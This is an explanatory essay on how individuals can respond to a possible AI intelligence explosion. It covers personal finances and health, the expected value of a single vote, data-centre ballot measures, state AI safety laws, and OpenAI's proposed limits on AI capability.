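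### Work, savings and health

Dana has the most control over her private choices, and an intelligence explosion changes few of them. She would be unwise to retrain as a bookkeeper, since AI can already do much of that work. A qualification in nursing or dementia care looks better, and would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

Some people wonder whether to save for retirement, since an intelligence explosion might leave them dead or make everyone rich. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her savings will be useless for one of those reasons. At an annual return of 3 percent, $100 would grow to $326 in 40 years. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that she couldn't use it, it would be worth $261 to her on average, so saving still makes sense. Her savings would also help her most if wages collapsed while she still had bills to pay, which is the outcome she should fear most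 as a worker.

Shares in AI companies could in theory make up for lost wages. But if Dana invested $2,000 and it grew tenfold, she would have $20,000, which wouldn't replace her wages for long. Competition could also drive down profits and make the shares crash even if the technology succeeded. Shares are useful insurance only for people with much more capital than Dana has.

Walter has a slightly stronger reason to take his heart pills and keep his appointments, which he should be doing anyway. Suppose each year brings a 2 percent chance of a treatment that would give him ten more years. Surviving another year is then worth about 1.2 years to him, the year itself plus 2 percent of ten. He could also keep some cash, a paper list of his prescriptions and, if his doctor agrees, a few weeks' spare medicine. These would help in the kind of internet outage that Amodei fears, and in a bad storm.

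None of this would protect Dana or Walter from a coup or from extinction. They depend on governments and companies for that. Most people seem to agree. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how much various groups could reduce the risk of human extinction if they wanted to. Respondents gave governments 5.8 out of 7, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and typical citizens 3.0.

### What one vote is worth

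Citizens choose governments, but a single vote almost never decides an election. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argue that voting can still be rational for someone who cares about other people. In a larger electorate, one vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and these two effects roughly cancel out.

Suppose an election looks tied, and forecasts of each side's vote share are typically off by about 4 percentage points. Then the chance that one vote decides the election is about 10 divided by the number of voters. Suppose also that half of all residents vote, and that the better candidate would reduce each resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, for example by passing a good AI safety law. If a life is worth $10 million, that benefit is worth $100 per resident.

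| Voters | Residents | Chance that one vote decides | Expected benefit to the voter | Expected benefit to all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 cents | $2,000 |
| 5 million | 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | 0.02 cents | $2,000 |
| 50 million | 100 million | 1 in 5 million | 0.002 cents | $2,000 |

If Dana cared only about herself, she would be better off staying home in every case. But if she cares about a stranger even 1 percent as much as about herself, a vote in any of these elections is worth about $20 to her, which is decent pay for half an hour.

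The $2,000 benefit shrinks under less favourable assumptions. If forecasters expect a 60–40 result, Dana's chance of deciding it is about 23 times smaller, and the expected benefit falls to about $90. If the race is level but she is only 55 percent sure which candidate is better, she has a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm, so the expected benefit falls to $200. The reduction in risk is also a guess. For someone who puts the danger from AI at 1 percent, the assumed reduction would remove a thousandth of that danger.

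If the candidates would do the same thing about AI, voting for one over the other won't change what is done about it. That is a practical problem, because few Americans in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Asking candidates what they would do may therefore be worth more than just voting. A state legislator in Illinois represents a little over 100,000 people and has probably heard from very few of them about AI audits. Nobody has measured how many letters it takes to change a legislator's mind, but writing one takes less than an evening.

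### What was open to influence in late 2026

Voters had the most direct say over data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The results fit the earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 49 percent of adults opposed data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them.

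Opponents of data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Their votes could still slow AI a little, since researchers need computers for their experiments. But a company can build in another town or country, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software could begin on chips that companies already own. Blocking a data centre is also a blunt way to influence AI safety, because it can hinder careful and reckless developers alike.

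State laws address the danger more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

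These laws are modest. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before then. None of the requirements limits how fast a company may develop AI. But outsiders would learn about dangerous incidents sooner, and because a company can hardly write a safety plan that applies only in Illinois, voters in a few states can affect how companies treat people everywhere else.

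On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

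OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, which describes how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticised the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argues that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results and can become more capable without predicting text any better.

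Kaplan's objection is serious, because a speed limit is of little use if it relies on the wrong measure. Dana can't contribute much to an argument about perplexity, but other parts of the proposal need no expertise, such as whether the limits should be law or a voluntary promise, and whether the companies should judge their own safeguards. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so most Americans probably want more than a voluntary agreement among those leaders.

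### The fatalist's case

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes similar resignation among the public, which is anxious about AI but sees its expansion as all but inevitable.

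The fatalist has good evidence. Large majorities want safety standards and human control, yet Mousicos reported in late October that the United States had passed no federal laws on AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown. If one country slowed down, companies elsewhere could carry on, which worried some of the conservative men in the focus groups run by Engagious. Someone in a country with no leading AI companies can't vote for any of the governments that regulate those companies.

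But the lack of a federal law doesn't show that voters are powerless. Only 4 percent of voters put AI among their two main issues, so a politician loses little by ignoring what the rest think about it. People mostly got what they wanted in the data-centre votes, where they could decide the matter themselves. Most of the men who worried about China also supported a binding international agreement, which governments can negotiate and voters can ask for. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with changing some policy since 1945. Many other groups must have failed, so we can't infer much about the odds from that figure, but it does show that campaigning sometimes works.

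The fatalist's case is stronger if an explosion comes very soon. Americans next elect a president and Congress in November 2028, so anyone who expects an explosion in 2027 should think that election will come too late. But if the chance of an explosion is 2 percent each year, there is about a 96 percent chance that the election will come first. People with no election coming up can still write to their current representatives.

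Politicians can affect what happens in Theusch's own example. A state could require a human driver in every heavy truck, or make companies that replace their drivers pay for retraining. Either law might be a mistake, since self-driving trucks could prevent crashes and make goods cheaper, but a truck driver is well placed to join that argument without knowing any theory of recursive self-improvement.
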